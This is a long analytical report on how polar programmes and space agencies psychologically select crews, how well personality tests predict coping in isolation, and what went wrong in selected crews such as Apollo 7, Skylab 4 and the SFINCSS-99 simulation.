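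Some of these rules have more to do with logistics than with temperament. A person whose medication controls their attention deficit disorder well can go in summer but not in winter, because the programme cannot guarantee the supply of pills.

The same guidelines require people going to the South Pole to pass a behavioural health assessment separate from the medical process. That is hard to reconcile with the policy issued three months earlier, which treats such assessments as something NSF has replaced.

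In the US programme, a psychologist's opinion can count against a candidate but does not disqualify them on its own. The medical reviewers weigh it with everything else, and a candidate they find unqualified can ask for a waiver, which NSF grants or refuses. According to NSF, rejected candidates also have a right to the reasons in writing. Applicants to NASA in the early 1980s did not have this right.

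Britain long chose its winter crews without psychological tests. *Seleksjon av personell til overvintring i Antarktis* (Orre, Eriksen and colleagues, 2005) reports that from 1999 to 2003 the British Antarctic Survey relied on a thorough medical examination and interviews by people who had wintered themselves. No psychologist took part in the decision, but the interviewers still judged character. They turned down 112 of the applicants in the study and put 6 on a reserve list, sometimes giving more than one reason. The most common reason was that other candidates were more suitable (59 cases), followed by inability to do the job (42) and "personality" (20). In 10 cases they thought the person would not suit the rest of the crew.

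Australia makes much more use of group exercises. Technical experts and doctors first screen the applications. Applicants who pass have a technical interview, medical and psychological assessments, and a 24-hour stay at an assessment centre, where a panel watches them in small and large group discussions. In 2021 the panel looked for a strong work ethic, a positive contribution to the community, respect for rules, and willingness to share chores. These qualities resemble the Navy's three parts, including acceptance of authority. The programme has had its own psychologist since 2011 to manage the psychological assessments. Scientists and station doctors do not go through this process, so it selects only part of a winter crew.

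The French and Italian polar programmes choose Concordia's crew in collaboration with ESA. *Effects of one year of extreme isolation in Antarctica* (Klos, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) lists medical, physiological and psychological evaluations and interviews, but does not mention whether a psychologist can reject a candidate outright.

### How choosy a programme can be

The Antarctic programmes discussed here have had far fewer applicants for each place than NASA, which had almost 400 in 2009. A fairer comparison might count only the people NASA interviewed, about 14 for each place. For the 1966 season, the Navy also had about 14 applicants for each hospital corpsman's post at the small stations, but only five for each cook's post. British selectors chose 91 winterers from the 290 applicants whom Orre and colleagues studied, or nearly one in three.

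An Antarctic programme has to fill every trade, from radio operator to generator mechanic, so it cannot simply take the best people who apply. Volunteers became scarcer for the 1966 and 1967 seasons, and the Navy had difficulty filling every position. Philip Law, who directed Australia's expeditions from 1947 to 1966, admitted that he sometimes had to compromise on quality to keep the national programme going. A programme short of candidates can still select out unsuitable people, but it has little room to select in the most suitable ones.

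A project that wanted to emulate one person would be closer to NASA's situation, with one place to fill and perhaps a great many volunteers. If it wanted a cook, a mechanic and a physicist, or their equivalents in research, it would face the Antarctic programmes' problem of having fewer candidates for each specialist job.

Different jobs also suit different people. Gunderson describes the cook as one of the busiest people at a station, with others around him nearly all day. The radio operator spends long periods alone. The hospital corpsman often has hardly any medical work in winter, so he does odd jobs and tends to feel less useful as the year goes on. His role needs someone mature and self-sufficient who can do without much recognition. The Navy's researchers eventually developed separate equations to predict the performance of construction workers, administrative and technical staff,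 and civilian scientists.

Antarctic programmes also have less time to correct a selection mistake. NASA's recruits train for nearly two years before they can fly, while Australia's expeditioners train for between two and ten weeks. Programmes can partly make up for this by choosing people who have been before, because their record in Antarctica should be a better guide than a day at an assessment centre. Australia has historically relied on at least 40 per cent of its staff returning for another season.

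A winter crew may work for several employers. The US sends about 3,200 people to Antarctica each year, including government staff, university scientists, contractors and military personnel. NSF relies on the employers to make sure their people have the right skills, and itself checks only whether they are medically and psychologically fit to go. Having different employers can cause resentment that no personality test would prevent. In the 1960s, for example, a Navy electronics technician might work beside a civilian who earned much more for the same job.

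### Fitting in with the station

Selectors have so far looked for good qualities in individuals. Aspa Sarris, an Australian psychologist, argues that they should also consider how well a person fits the station's culture.

Nash and colleagues describe how such a culture develops. People arrive with different backgrounds and values, discover what they have in common and what they dislike, and form subgroups. If things go well, the whole crew then settles on shared rules, many about ordinary things such as cleaning up after yourself and helping the chef. Crews change every year, but rituals such as a midwinter plunge into icy water preserve some of the culture.

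A crew member could easily fail to fit in. In Gunderson's records, 99 per cent of the scientists had been to college, compared with 5 per cent of the cooks. Disagreements about how clean to keep the station often caused friction. Gunderson thought that rigid opinions on any such subject might lead to conflict, whichever side a person took.

Sarris surveyed 115 people who had worked at Australian stations between 1950 and 2000. Extraversion was the only personality trait that predicted how well they had adapted. Predictions improved when she also considered station culture, and people who felt they fitted in were more satisfied with the job.

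This is suggestive, but the respondents were recalling their winters, in some cases decades later, and they reported both their own fit and their own satisfaction. Someone who enjoyed the winter for other reasons might well remember having fitted in. Selectors would also find the result hard to apply, because candidates cannot report how well they fit a crew that has not yet formed.

The Navy's data give some independent support to the broader idea that the same trait can help in one place and hurt in another. Men with many hobbies and social activities tended to get better ratings at McMurdo but worse ones at the small stations, presumably because there was so little for them to do there. Gunderson used questionnaires that the men had filled in months before they left, so a good or bad winter could not have affected their answers. But this pattern concerns fit with a station's facilities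 more than with its culture.

The main objection to selecting for cultural fit is that the existing culture may be bad. About a quarter of Australia's expeditioners are women. In interviews in 2021, women who had worked at Australian stations often called the culture "blokey", and some described harassment, whereas men seldom mentioned difficulty fitting in. Sarris had also found that men reported a better fit than women did. If selectors prefer candidates who will fit in, and those who fit in are more likely to return, a mostly male station could stay that way without anyone intending it.

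Some of the people interviewed had helped with selection themselves. One relied partly on gut feeling and on imagining how a candidate would make her feel at the station. Another said that she too had doubts about slightly eccentric candidates, although in her experience such people often held a station together. These accounts show how selectors judging whether a candidate will fit in can end up counting difference against them. They cannot show how often good candidates lose a place this way, because only 17 people were interviewed about selection, all of them volunteers.

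Selectors can reduce that risk by defining fit narrowly. It matters to any crew whether a candidate will do a share of the cleaning, tolerate other people's habits and drink sensibly, and a group exercise can provide some evidence of this. A panel drawn mainly from former expeditioners may find it hard to separate these traits from mere resemblance to the people already there. The Australian programme has since revised its list of personal qualities and moved part of the selection process to outside assessors, partly to reduce bias.

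## How well does selection predict who will cope?

All these programmes assume that what selectors observe beforehand will still matter months later, during a polar winter or in orbit. Researchers have tested this in a few groups of winter-overs and astronauts. They have generally found that traits predict conduct, but only weakly, and some findings contradict each other.

### Measuring a prediction

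A test's predictive validity is how well its scores agree with a criterion, such as a commander's rating. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0 means someone's score doesn't help predict their rating, while an r of 1 means the score determines the rating exactly. A negative r means high scorers tended to get lower ratings.

Squaring the correlation, r, gives the variance explained, the share of the differences in people's ratings that goes along with differences in their scores. A correlation of 0.3 therefore explains 9 per cent of the variance. The other 91 per cent reflects everything the test didn't measure, including luck, the rest of the crew and raters' mistakes.

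An unreliable criterion can make a good test look poor. In Gunderson's study, for example, leaders' and crewmates' ratings correlated at 0.63. If both groups were equally good judges of the same thing, even a perfect test could not correlate above about 0.88 with their average rating.

Range restriction has a similar effect. A correlation weakens when researchers can study only people who passed selection. Suppose a test correlates at 0.35 with performance across all applicants, and a programme takes the top 10 per cent of scorers. Within that group the correlation would be only about 0.15, because everyone in it scored high. A researcher who studied only the crew would conclude that the test explained 2 per cent of the variance in performance, rather than the 12 per cent it explained across all applicants. Most studies of crews have some version of this problem.

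### 657 American winters

The largest of these studies, *Predictors of Behavior and Performance in Extreme Environments* (Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues, 2000), used the Navy's records on 657 men who wintered at American Antarctic stations between 1963 and 1974. During screening, the men had answered questionnaires about their background, their personality and what they wanted from other people, such as affection. The study compared their answers with a combined rating by crewmates and supervisors, the number of crewmates who named each man as an ideal winter companion, and his own report of depressive symptoms.

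The men's background, personality and interpersonal needs, along with their stations' characteristics, explained 9 to 17 per cent of the variance, depending on the criterion. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.30 to 0.41. Men tended to do better on more than one criterion if they were in the military, wanted little affection from others, and were low in neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and bad moods), extraversion and conscientiousness.

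*Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights*, a companion paper by much the same team, describes something narrower than low conscientiousness, a low need for order and achievement. Men with a strong need for order got lower ratings for emotional stability and leadership, and men with a strong need for achievement got lower ratings for social compatibility. The researchers suggest that anyone determined to finish a project on schedule will be frustrated at a station where equipment keeps failing and supplies go missing. This doesn't mean that careless people winter well, since men who described themselves as absent-minded got lower ratings as leaders.

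No single trait predicted much. For most of the significant effects in the companion paper, a man who scored one standard deviation above average on a trait (higher than about 84 per cent of the others) had his expected rating shifted by only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Palinkas and colleagues concluded that there are "few, if any, traits that serve as useful predictors" of performance in winter.

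The range of 9 to 17 per cent could be too high or too low. It includes the effects of the station, which don't help to choose between two candidates for the same place. At least in the companion paper, the researchers also used a procedure that selects the predictors that best fit the data, and a formula built that way usually does worse on new people. On the other hand, all 657 men had passed the Navy's psychological screening, so range restriction probably lowered the figures. Nobody knows which of these errors is larger.

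Military men's advantage may partly reflect who rated them. *Antarctic Space Analog Program*, the final report to NASA, notes that the link between a man's background and his crewmates' opinion of him depended on how common that background was in the crew. The report also recommends highly motivated people as leaders, but in the companion paper highly motivated men were rated lower for leadership. Both draw on the same 657 men, so a selector should be wary of the detailed findings.

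Questions about a man's past gave equally mixed results. Gunderson found that men with a history of arrests, truancy, expulsion from school or running away from home got worse ratings at both McMurdo and the small stations. Other patterns are harder to explain. At the small stations, men who never went to church and men who went regularly both seemed steadier than men who went now and then. Married sailors got better ratings at McMurdo but not at the small stations. Researchers who try dozens of questions will find some patterns by chance, so the ones that recur in different places deserve the most trust.

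### What a correlation of 0.35 is worth

A correlation of 0.35 is near the middle of the range that Palinkas and colleagues found, so it is a fair if slightly generous guess at what a programme could achieve. Suppose an agency has a test this good, gives it to a large pool of applicants and takes the top 10 per cent. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, and performance rises steadily with scores, the benefit works out as follows:

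1. The top 10 per cent of scorers are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the test.
2. Multiplying by the correlation gives their expected performance, 0.35 × 1.75, or about 0.6 standard deviations above the applicant average. An applicant at that level would outperform about 73 per cent of the pool.
3. Individuals still vary almost as much as before, because the test explains only 12 per cent of the variance. About 26 per cent of the people chosen will perform below the applicant average.

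If the agency had chosen people at random, half of them would have been below the applicant average. The test nearly halves that share, which is well worth having for an agency that sends people every year, but it gives much less assurance about any particular crew. In a crew of 12 chosen with the test, about three people would be below average, and the chance of having none would be about 3 per cent.

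The benefit also depends on having plenty of applicants. A programme that must take one in three, as the British did, would gain a little under 0.4 standard deviations from the same test, and about 35 per cent of the people it chose would be below average.

### The British trial

Most studies look back at people whom selectors had already chosen partly for the traits in question. The British Antarctic Survey allowed a better test from 1999, when it began letting researchers give its applicants nine psychological questionnaires. The selection panel never saw the scores and went on choosing people in its usual way, so range restriction should have been mild. *Psychological selection of Antarctic personnel* (Grant, Eriksen and colleagues, 2007) reports the results for 348 applicants.

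The researchers measured agreement between the scores and the panel's choices using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was below 0.20. The panel often turned people down because another candidate was more suitable, which a personality test could hardly have anticipated, so the low agreement does not mean that the panel chose badly.

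The abstract by Grant and colleagues gives two counts of the people selected, 121 and 177. The smaller may cover only those chosen to winter, and the larger may add summer staff and reserves. This is a guess, but the trial's interim report, by Orre and colleagues, used those categories and had similar proportions. In that report, 31 per cent of applicants were chosen to winter and 48 per cent were chosen in any category, compared with 35 and 51 per cent in the final figures.

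After each winter, station commanders reported on how well people had adapted, covering 140 people in all. Those judged exceptionally well adapted scored higher for openness, which roughly means curiosity about new ideas and experiences (odds ratio 5.2). With that ratio, if 10 in 100 people in a less open group did exceptionally well, about 37 in 100 would do so in the more open group. People with poor reports scored higher for defensive hostility (odds ratio 4.2).

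Emotion-focused coping, or managing one's feelings about a problem rather than the problem itself, was more common among people with good reports (odds ratio 2.7) and less common among those with poor ones (0.3). This makes sense in a place where many problems can't be fixed until spring.

These odds ratios are large, but they are based on few people. In the interim data, commanders had placed only 9 of 74 people in the top category and 11 in the bottom two. If those proportions held, the final figures depend on about 17 exceptional people and 21 poor ones. The nine questionnaires also yielded more than 20 scores, so one or two might have looked important by chance. Grant and colleagues concluded that adding the tests would improve selection. They may well be right, but a programme should try these scales on new applicants before relying on them.

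The interim report gives a more detailed look at one questionnaire. It sorts people into three profiles:

- **Right stuff** means ambitious, hard-working and considerate.
- **Wrong stuff** means competitive and insensitive to others.
- **No stuff** means low in ambition and drive.

Of the 27 "right stuff" people, 12 (44 per cent) adapted very well or exceptionally, compared with 14 of 37 "no stuff" people (38 per cent) and 2 of 10 "wrong stuff" people (20 per cent). Psychologists would have expected this order, but the groups are far too small to establish it. Orre and colleagues compared the raw counts of 14 and 12 and saw signs that commanders preferred people with the "no stuff" profile, but that group was larger to begin with.

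Women were less likely than men to be selected but performed better in service. One would expect this if the panel required more of women, because the women who passed would then be better on average. The same pattern could also arise if women applied for different jobs, so it does not prove bias. It is still a better-documented warning than the lopsided rejections by NASA's psychiatrist, because in this case researchers could see how the successful candidates performed.

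### Astronauts rated by astronauts

NASA long resisted collecting performance data, but a few studies from around 1990 obtained ratings. Rose, Helmreich and colleagues obtained them for all 84 astronauts then serving apart from the newest class. Astronauts who combined a strong drive to achieve with good interpersonal skills appeared most often in their peers' top five and least often in the bottom five.

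In *Assessments of Astronaut Effectiveness* (1993), Rose and colleagues found the ratings reliable, with reasonable agreement between methods. Astronauts were more likely to be assigned flights if they were senior and if their peers rated them competent. Peer ratings for personality and group living made no difference. An agency that used flight assignments as its criterion would therefore learn almost nothing about who was good to live with.

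*Psychological Predictors of Astronaut Effectiveness* (Rose et al., 1994) compared personality scores with effectiveness for 65 astronauts. Effective astronauts tended to be agreeable and low in impatience, egotism and openness. They also tended to score high on a scale the researchers describe as "subordinate and gullible". Deference may have been useful on short shuttle flights directed by ground controllers, but few people would want gullibility in a mind chosen for emulation.

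The relationships were nonlinear. In this group, astronauts with low scores for undesirable traits such as irritability were all among the most effective, while those with high scores were found at every level of effectiveness. Such a scale is therefore better suited to selecting people in than to selecting them out.

This was probably not a strict test of prediction, because the serving astronauts in the 1992 study took the questionnaires after joining, and the 65 seem to come from the same group. Years of success or disappointment in the job could have influenced how they described themselves. They had also all passed one of the most severe selection processes, so range restriction must have been considerable.

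Other studies compare personality with success in selection itself. *Personality characteristics and trait clusters in final stage astronaut selection* (Musson, Sandal and Helmreich, 2004) examined 259 people who reached the final stage of NASA's selection between 1989 and 1995. Orre and colleagues report that the study found the same three profiles that earlier researchers had found among airline pilots, including the competitive and insensitive "wrong stuff" profile.

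*Psychometric personality differences between candidates in astronaut selection* (Mittelstädt, Pecena and colleagues, 2016) covers 902 candidates in ESA's 2008–09 round. The basic aptitude tests eliminated 710, the assessment centre or interview eliminated 146, and 46 were recommended. Two personality scales, for achievement and vitality, correlated at 0.19 and 0.18 with the panel's rating after the final interview, so each explained between 3 and 4 per cent of the variance in that rating. These correlations don't measure how either scale relates to performance in flight.

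Candidates who failed the aptitude tests also had higher neuroticism scores, averaging 49.8, compared with 45.4 and 41.6 in the two groups who got further. The researchers discuss test anxiety as a possible influence. An anxious person may do badly in an exam with a career at stake but perform well elsewhere.

### Traits that help in one place and hurt in another

The findings for polar crews and astronauts agree about some traits and conflict about others.

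| Trait | Polar winters | Astronauts |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety and irritability | Low neuroticism is better (Palinkas and colleagues) | Low irritability is better (Rose and colleagues) |
| Hostility and egotism | Low hostility is better (Grant and colleagues) | Low egotism is better (Rose and colleagues) |
| Openness | High is better (Grant and colleagues) | Low is better (Rose and colleagues) |
| Drive to achieve | Low is better for compatibility (Palinkas and colleagues) | High is better, if combined with interpersonal skill (Rose, Helmreich and colleagues) |

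Differences between the jobs could explain the conflict over openness. A shuttle crew had a week or two of tightly planned work, and someone keen to try new methods might have been a nuisance. An Antarctic winter is long and uneventful. British winter-overs told Orre and colleagues about extreme boredom, and people who are curious about many things may find more to do. The Navy's data offer some support for this, since men who expressed a lot of boredom at screening later got lower ratings for ability, stability, compatibility and overall performance.

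The raters also judged different things. British commanders assessed how well people had adapted to life on a base, whereas astronauts and their supervisors assessed professional effectiveness. Someone who is good company through the winter could easily be only average at operating a robotic arm.

The least likely explanation seems to be that the groups differed in how open they were. If a moderate amount of openness were best, more of it would help in a group mostly below that level and hurt in a group mostly above it. But this would require astronauts to be more open than Antarctic staff, and *Personality, Culture Fit, and Job Outcomes on Australian Antarctic Stations* (Sarris, 2006) found that Australian expeditioners were already more open than the general population.

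It is also quite possible that one of the two results is a fluke. Rose and colleagues had 65 people, and the British finding depends on perhaps 17. Both teams examined many scales and reported the ones that stood out. The difference between the jobs is a plausible explanation, but anyone could construct it after seeing the results, and the opposite pattern would have been nearly as easy to explain. Until somebody repeats the studies, a selector would do better to leave openness out of the scoring.

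The conflict over achievement matters more in practice because selectors act on it. ESA's panel gave somewhat higher ratings to candidates with high achievement scores, while the Navy's winter crews found men with a strong need for achievement harder to get on with. But the Navy's finding may not apply to every small station. Corneliussen, Leon and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Traits, Personal Values, and Conflict Resolution*, studied ten Danish servicemen in Greenland, whose main work included keeping a gravel airstrip open. One man whom supervisors rated as excellent scored more than two standard deviations above average on conscientiousness. He is only one case, but he hardly fits the picture of somebody with little need for order. He scored two standard deviations below average on neuroticism, which fits the other results.

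Emotional steadiness and a lack of hostility are therefore the safest traits to select for, because the findings on them hold across different decades, countries, jobs and kinds of rater. Most people would have guessed both traits, so the research has given selectors little advantage over common sense.

### Who becomes ill or unhappy

*Incidence of psychiatric disorders after extended residence in Antarctica* (Palinkas, Glogower and colleagues, 2004) found that 5.2 per cent of people who spent the winter there developed a psychiatric disorder. Mood disorders made up 30 per cent of the cases, adjustment disorders (unusually severe reactions to an identifiable stress) 28 per cent, sleep disorders 21 per cent, personality disorders 12 per cent and substance-related disorders 9 per cent. Orre and colleagues cite an earlier American study that also found a rate of about 5 per cent, which they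 describe as lower than in the general population but perhaps higher than one would expect in people who had passed screening.

Screening could have prevented only some of these cases. A personality disorder is by definition long-standing, so in principle an examiner could have found it before departure. Personality disorders account for about 6 cases per 1,000 winter-overs. Adjustment and sleep disorders make up nearly half of the total, and many of them presumably began in Antarctica, after selection was over. According to USC, Palinkas has said that many people who cope badly in polar settings have no history of mental disorder.

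Milder unhappiness is much more common and a little easier to predict. *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms* (Fukunishi, Ono and colleagues, 2024) followed 68 members of Japanese wintering parties who had scored in the normal range on a depression questionnaire before leaving, after excluding 16 others who scored as at least mildly depressed. The participants answered the questionnaire again every three months in Antarctica. Twenty-five reached the threshold for mild depression at least once, and eight of those scored high enough to count as having major depression.

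Slight symptoms before departure predicted later ones. Each extra point on the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, multiplied the odds of depression in Antarctica by about 1.9. Each extra point of neuroticism on a 12-point scale multiplied them by about 1.4. For someone with an average risk of 37 per cent, one more point of neuroticism would raise it to about 45 per cent. Anxiety and poor sleep before departure did not significantly predict depression once the researchers allowed for age and existing symptoms.

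An American study of 119 people who wintered in 1989 gave a similar result. Of everything researchers measured beforehand, only existing depressive symptoms independently predicted symptoms late in the winter. But some people may simply be readier than others to report low mood on a questionnaire, both at home and in Antarctica, so a commander's rating would be a more independent check.

Alfano, Bower and colleagues, in *Mental Health, Physical Symptoms and Biomarkers of Stress during Prolonged Exposure*, had less success using traits to predict who would cope. They enrolled 110 people at McMurdo and the South Pole and measured how well they tolerated distress, how much they feared symptoms of anxiety, and how much difficulty they had managing their emotions. They compared these three traits with three measures of mental health at the end of the study. Only one of the nine combinations showed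 a significant link, with people who had difficulty managing their emotions ending up with fewer positive feelings such as enthusiasm and pride. With nine comparisons, one result that strong would turn up by chance about one time in six.

The same study includes a rare comparison of a psychologically screened crew with an unscreened one. At the time, the American programme interviewed people bound for the South Pole but gave those going to McMurdo only a medical examination. The McMurdo staff reported more anxiety throughout, and more restlessness and inattention in the early months. Alfano and colleagues suggest that the lack of screening may explain the early difference, but McMurdo is also several times larger, people can leave it during the winter, and only 22 of the 110 participants were at the Pole. Seven participants left the study because they were evacuated in an emergency for medical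 or behavioural reasons, which the researchers do not separate.

### Why most rejections would be mistakes

Even a fairly accurate test for future breakdowns would reject mainly people who would have been fine, because breakdowns are rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of applicants would break down. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity of 70 per cent, meaning that it catches 70 per cent of those people, and a specificity of 90 per cent, meaning that it correctly passes 90 per cent of everyone else. For 1,000 applicants the results would be:

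| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would break down | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Would be fine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

Only 35 of the 130 people rejected, or 27 per cent, would have broken down. The test still lowers the rate of breakdown from 5 per cent among all applicants to 1.7 per cent among those accepted, but it also rejects 95 sound candidates.

These accuracy figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get because programmes do not send the people they reject. The 5 per cent is also uncertain, because the measured rates come from winter-overs whom programmes had already accepted, and the rate among all applicants could be higher. With the same test, about 44 per cent of rejections would be correct if the rate were 10 per cent, but only one in eight if it were 2 per cent.

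## What has gone wrong in crews that passed selection?

Even a good test accepts some people who go on to do badly. Selected crews have quarrelled, returned early and occasionally had physical fights. Many of these incidents are known only from a memoir or a few press reports, and most have a plausible cause other than a badly chosen crew member.

### Crews against the ground

Apollo 7, the first crewed Apollo flight, spent 11 days in orbit in October 1968. Its commander, Wally Schirra, soon came down with a heavy cold. He refused to make a television broadcast at the scheduled time and complained about tests that controllers had added to the flight plan. The crew also left their helmets off for the return to Earth, against the controllers' wishes, so they could clear their ears as the cabin pressure rose. None of the three flew in space again, although Schirra had already said he would retire.

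The arguments took place over the radio, so nobody disputes that they happened, but it is harder to blame selection for them. Schirra was one of the seven Mercury astronauts. He took all the personality and stress tests of 1959, then flew successfully in 1962 and 1965. If psychologists had foreseen his behaviour on Apollo 7 and rejected him, NASA would have lost those flights as well. His cold, the crowded timetable and the deaths of three colleagues in the Apollo 1 fire the year before probably explain more of his behaviour than any trait he had in 1959.

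*Skylab 4*, a short online history of a later mission, compares that crew's discussions with Houston to those of Apollo 7. Gerald Carr, Edward Gibson and William Pogue were the third and last crew of Skylab, the first American space station. They launched in November 1973 and stayed for 84 days. According to legend, they went on strike on 27 December, turning off the radio and taking the day off.

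NASA's *The Real Story of the Skylab 4 “Strike” in Space* traces the legend to two sources. In August 1976 the journalist Henry Cooper wrote in the *New Yorker* that the crew had held "a sort of sitdown strike" about halfway through the mission, and he put it more bluntly in a book the same year. A 1980 Harvard Business School case study, based largely on that book, added the date and the claim of radio silence. Neither Cooper nor the Harvard writers gave a source for these claims or interviewed the astronauts or anyone at NASA directly involved. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mutiny in Space* is one of many later versions of the story.

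NASA's historians checked the story against the radio transcripts, which the agency had published soon after the mission. On 27 December the crew did medical tests, observed the Sun for seven and a half hours, photographed parts of the Earth and made three television broadcasts. They had taken the previous day off, as controllers had scheduled, and Gibson spent some of it observing the Sun.

Skylab also lost radio contact for reasons that had nothing to do with the crew's behavior. On Christmas Day, its path took it out of range of every tracking station for a whole orbit, about 90 minutes. Three days later, a technical fault at the Madagascar station stopped controllers from reaching the crew. NASA suggests that people later mistook one of these gaps for a protest.

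The astronauts deny the strike too, but their accounts don't quite match NASA's. Astronomy's *Was there really a “mutiny” aboard the Skylab space station?* (2020) quotes Gibson as saying that the three men took turns on the radio, miscommunicated one day and failed to answer the ground for a whole orbit. That would make the silence a crew mistake rather than a gap in coverage. The National Space Society also rejects the strike, but quotes Carr as recalling that "we just had to take a day off". Jacobin's *Houston, We Have a Labor Dispute* (2021) accepts that there was no strike in the usual sense, but treats the episode as a lesson in workers' bargaining power.

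The alleged strike of 27 December almost certainly didn't happen. NASA has an obvious interest in denying a mutiny, but the transcripts have been public for decades and record a full day's work on that date. The crew may well have missed a call on another day.

Everyone agrees that the crew had too much to do. Managers had extended the mission from 56 days to as many as 84 and added medical experiments that the astronauts had little time to practise. They had also increased daily exercise by half and added two spacewalks to observe a comet. The previous crew had worked so fast that they raised expectations, according to *The Last Mission*, a chapter of NASA's official Skylab history. Planners started the new crew at roughly the pace the previous crew had reached by the end of its mission, even though none of the three had flown before and Pogue was sick at first.

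Carr later explained that anyone who made a mistake had to rush to catch up, and so made more mistakes. The crew repeatedly asked for a lighter schedule, but controllers did not provide one for several weeks. According to NASA, the crew was overworked and often behind by mid-December. AmericaSpace's *All the King's Horses* (2013) quotes Carr describing the first five weeks as "nothing but a 33-day fire drill".

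Late on 27 December (the 28th, according to AmericaSpace), Carr asked Mission Control for an assessment of the crew's performance and a discussion. On 30 December the two sides aired their grievances in three ten-minute conversations, one as Skylab passed over each of three tracking stations. The crew wanted protected days off, fewer tasks just before and after sleep, and time to put away one experiment before starting the next. Controllers gave them more freedom, and by the end of the mission the crew had done more science than planned. Neil Hutchinson, a flight director, later conceded that the control centre had not given the crew time to adjust to weightlessness.

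The same three people struggled under one timetable and did well under another, so their personalities can hardly have been the main problem. The comparison isn't clean, because six weeks of practice would have made them faster anyway, as it had the crew before them. But the tension with ground control eased after half an hour of frank conversation, which suggests that the schedule and the controllers' slow response mattered most. According to Astronomy, crews on the International Space Station now get time to settle in, and NASA has a policy against crews made up entirely of first-time fliers. That policy is a form of selection based on experience rather than temperament.

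### Missions cut short

*Human Health and Performance Risks of Space Exploration Missions* (McPhee and Charles, 2009), a NASA review of the evidence, lists three Soviet flights as having ended early for at least partly psychological reasons. For the general claim that this happened in the 1970s and 1980s, it cites a 1976 work by Cooper, apparently the writer who started the strike story. That work predates two of the flights, which took place in 1985 and 1987. The review cites a later source for those two, but each of the three early returns also has a possible physical explanation.

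**Soyuz 21 (1976).** Boris Volynov and Vitaly Zholobov left the Salyut 5 space station early after complaining of a pungent smell. According to McPhee and Charles, nobody found its source and other crews did not smell it. Because the two men had not been getting along, the review suggests the smell may have been a hallucination.

This inference is weak, since quarrelling does not normally make two people imagine the same smell. The next crew boarded the station more than five months later, and fumes from a small leak could have dispersed by then. According to other accounts, Zholobov had fallen ill and could no longer work properly. There may have been a real smell, an illness and a quarrel, and the published accounts don't establish which of them ended the mission.

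**Soyuz T-14 (1985).** Vladimir Vasyutin, the commander, complained of a prostate infection, and controllers brought the crew home from Salyut 7 after 65 days. McPhee and Charles report that doctors later believed the problem was partly psychological, but do not give the doctors' reasons. Other accounts describe a high fever, which would suggest a real infection. He could easily have been both infected and distressed. If the infection came first, a better medical examination might have kept him on the ground, but a personality test probably would not have.

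**Soyuz TM-2 (1987).** McPhee and Charles say only that this mission was cut short because of "apparent psychosocial factors". In the more common account, doctors noticed irregularities in Alexander Laveikin's heartbeat and had another cosmonaut replace him on the Mir space station after almost six months. His commander, Yuri Romanenko, stayed and continued the work until December. Doctors later cleared Laveikin to fly again.

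McPhee and Charles mention an otherwise healthy cosmonaut who needed medication for an irregular heartbeat after a long struggle with failing equipment. Stress can affect the heart, but a heart problem that may have been partly emotional is weak evidence that selectors chose the wrong person.

The Institute of Medicine's *Safe Passage* (2001), a report on astronauts' health, also repeats the claim that three Soviet missions ended early partly for psychological reasons. On the same page, it states that no space agency has documented behavioural problems serious enough to compromise a mission's objectives. Both statements can be true only if nobody properly documented the Soviet cases, and it seems nobody did.

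### Quarrels and low spirits

The most candid accounts of life within a crew come from diaries and memoirs. Valentin Lebedev spent 211 days on Salyut 7 in 1982 with one other cosmonaut. According to the Institute of Medicine, he was usually cheerful but had a conflict with his crewmate by the ninth day. After about two months any minor irritation made him jumpy, and later he slept badly from anxiety, but he kept all this to himself.

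Lebedev also took risks. Once, in a hurry to get at letters from home, he left off his safety goggles because they fogged up. He wrote that metal dust in his eye would have ended the flight. We know about this lapse only because he published his diary. He still completed what was then the longest spaceflight in history, so it would be odd to call his selection a mistake.

Jerry Linenger, an American who spent nearly five months on Mir in 1997, had prepared as thoroughly as he could but was still "astounded" at how much he had underestimated the strain. He felt isolated and alienated from his two Russian crewmates. Poor communications and what he saw as a lack of support annoyed him so much that he stopped talking to ground controllers after the first month.

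John Blaha, Linenger's predecessor on Mir, later said he had been depressed early in his stay. He had trained with two cosmonauts, but the Russians replaced both shortly before launch after one failed a medical examination. Blaha had to live with two men he barely knew while keeping up with a heavy workload. A psychologist assessing him years earlier could not have known who would be in his crew.

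The Institute of Medicine reports that both astronauts and cosmonauts found relations with the ground harder than with each other. This may be partly because it is safer to be angry with somebody hundreds of kilometres away. McPhee and Charles cite research on crews taking out their bad moods on Mission Control.

Russian doctors also worry about asthenia, a state of exhaustion, unstable mood and poor sleep that they associate with flights longer than four months. A study of Mir crews found no evidence of it, but the researchers checked only for its psychological symptoms, using a questionnaire written for other purposes.

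The worst documented trouble in a simulated mission happened in Moscow in 1999 and 2000, during the SFINCSS-99 isolation study. Four Russian men lived in a mock space station for 240 days, and an international crew that included one woman, a Canadian, joined them for 110. At a New Year party, two of the Russians had a fight that left blood on the walls, and one of the Russians kissed the Canadian woman against her will. The international crew complained about how the organisers responded, the hatch between the two groups stayed shut for a time, and a Japanese volunteer left the study early. The participants described these events to the press, and researchers later wrote about them.

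The organisers blamed much of the trouble on cultural differences. Those differences cannot explain the fight, which was between two men from the same country, and they do not excuse the kiss, which the woman had made clear she did not want. Selectors might have chosen a more compatible group, or at least avoided placing one woman among so many men. But the organisers could also have set rules for conduct between the crews beforehand and enforced them immediately. The Japanese volunteer was able to leave a bad situation, which would be impossible on the way to Mars.

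### Violence and harassment at polar stations

In October 2018, a worker at Bellingshausen, a Russian station on an island off the Antarctic Peninsula, stabbed a colleague in the chest. The victim was evacuated to Chile and survived. Newspapers around the world reported that the man attacked him for repeatedly giving away the endings of books. In another account, the victim had taunted him by offering him money to dance on a table. Neither explanation is well established. A Russian court dropped the case in 2019 after the two men reconciled, so no trial tested the evidence.

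Without knowing the motive, or what the station's managers had seen beforehand, nobody can say whether better selection would have prevented the stabbing. The two men had reportedly been in conflict for some time. If so, a station leader had a chance to separate them or send one home, and would have had much better evidence than a psychologist examining them before they left Russia.

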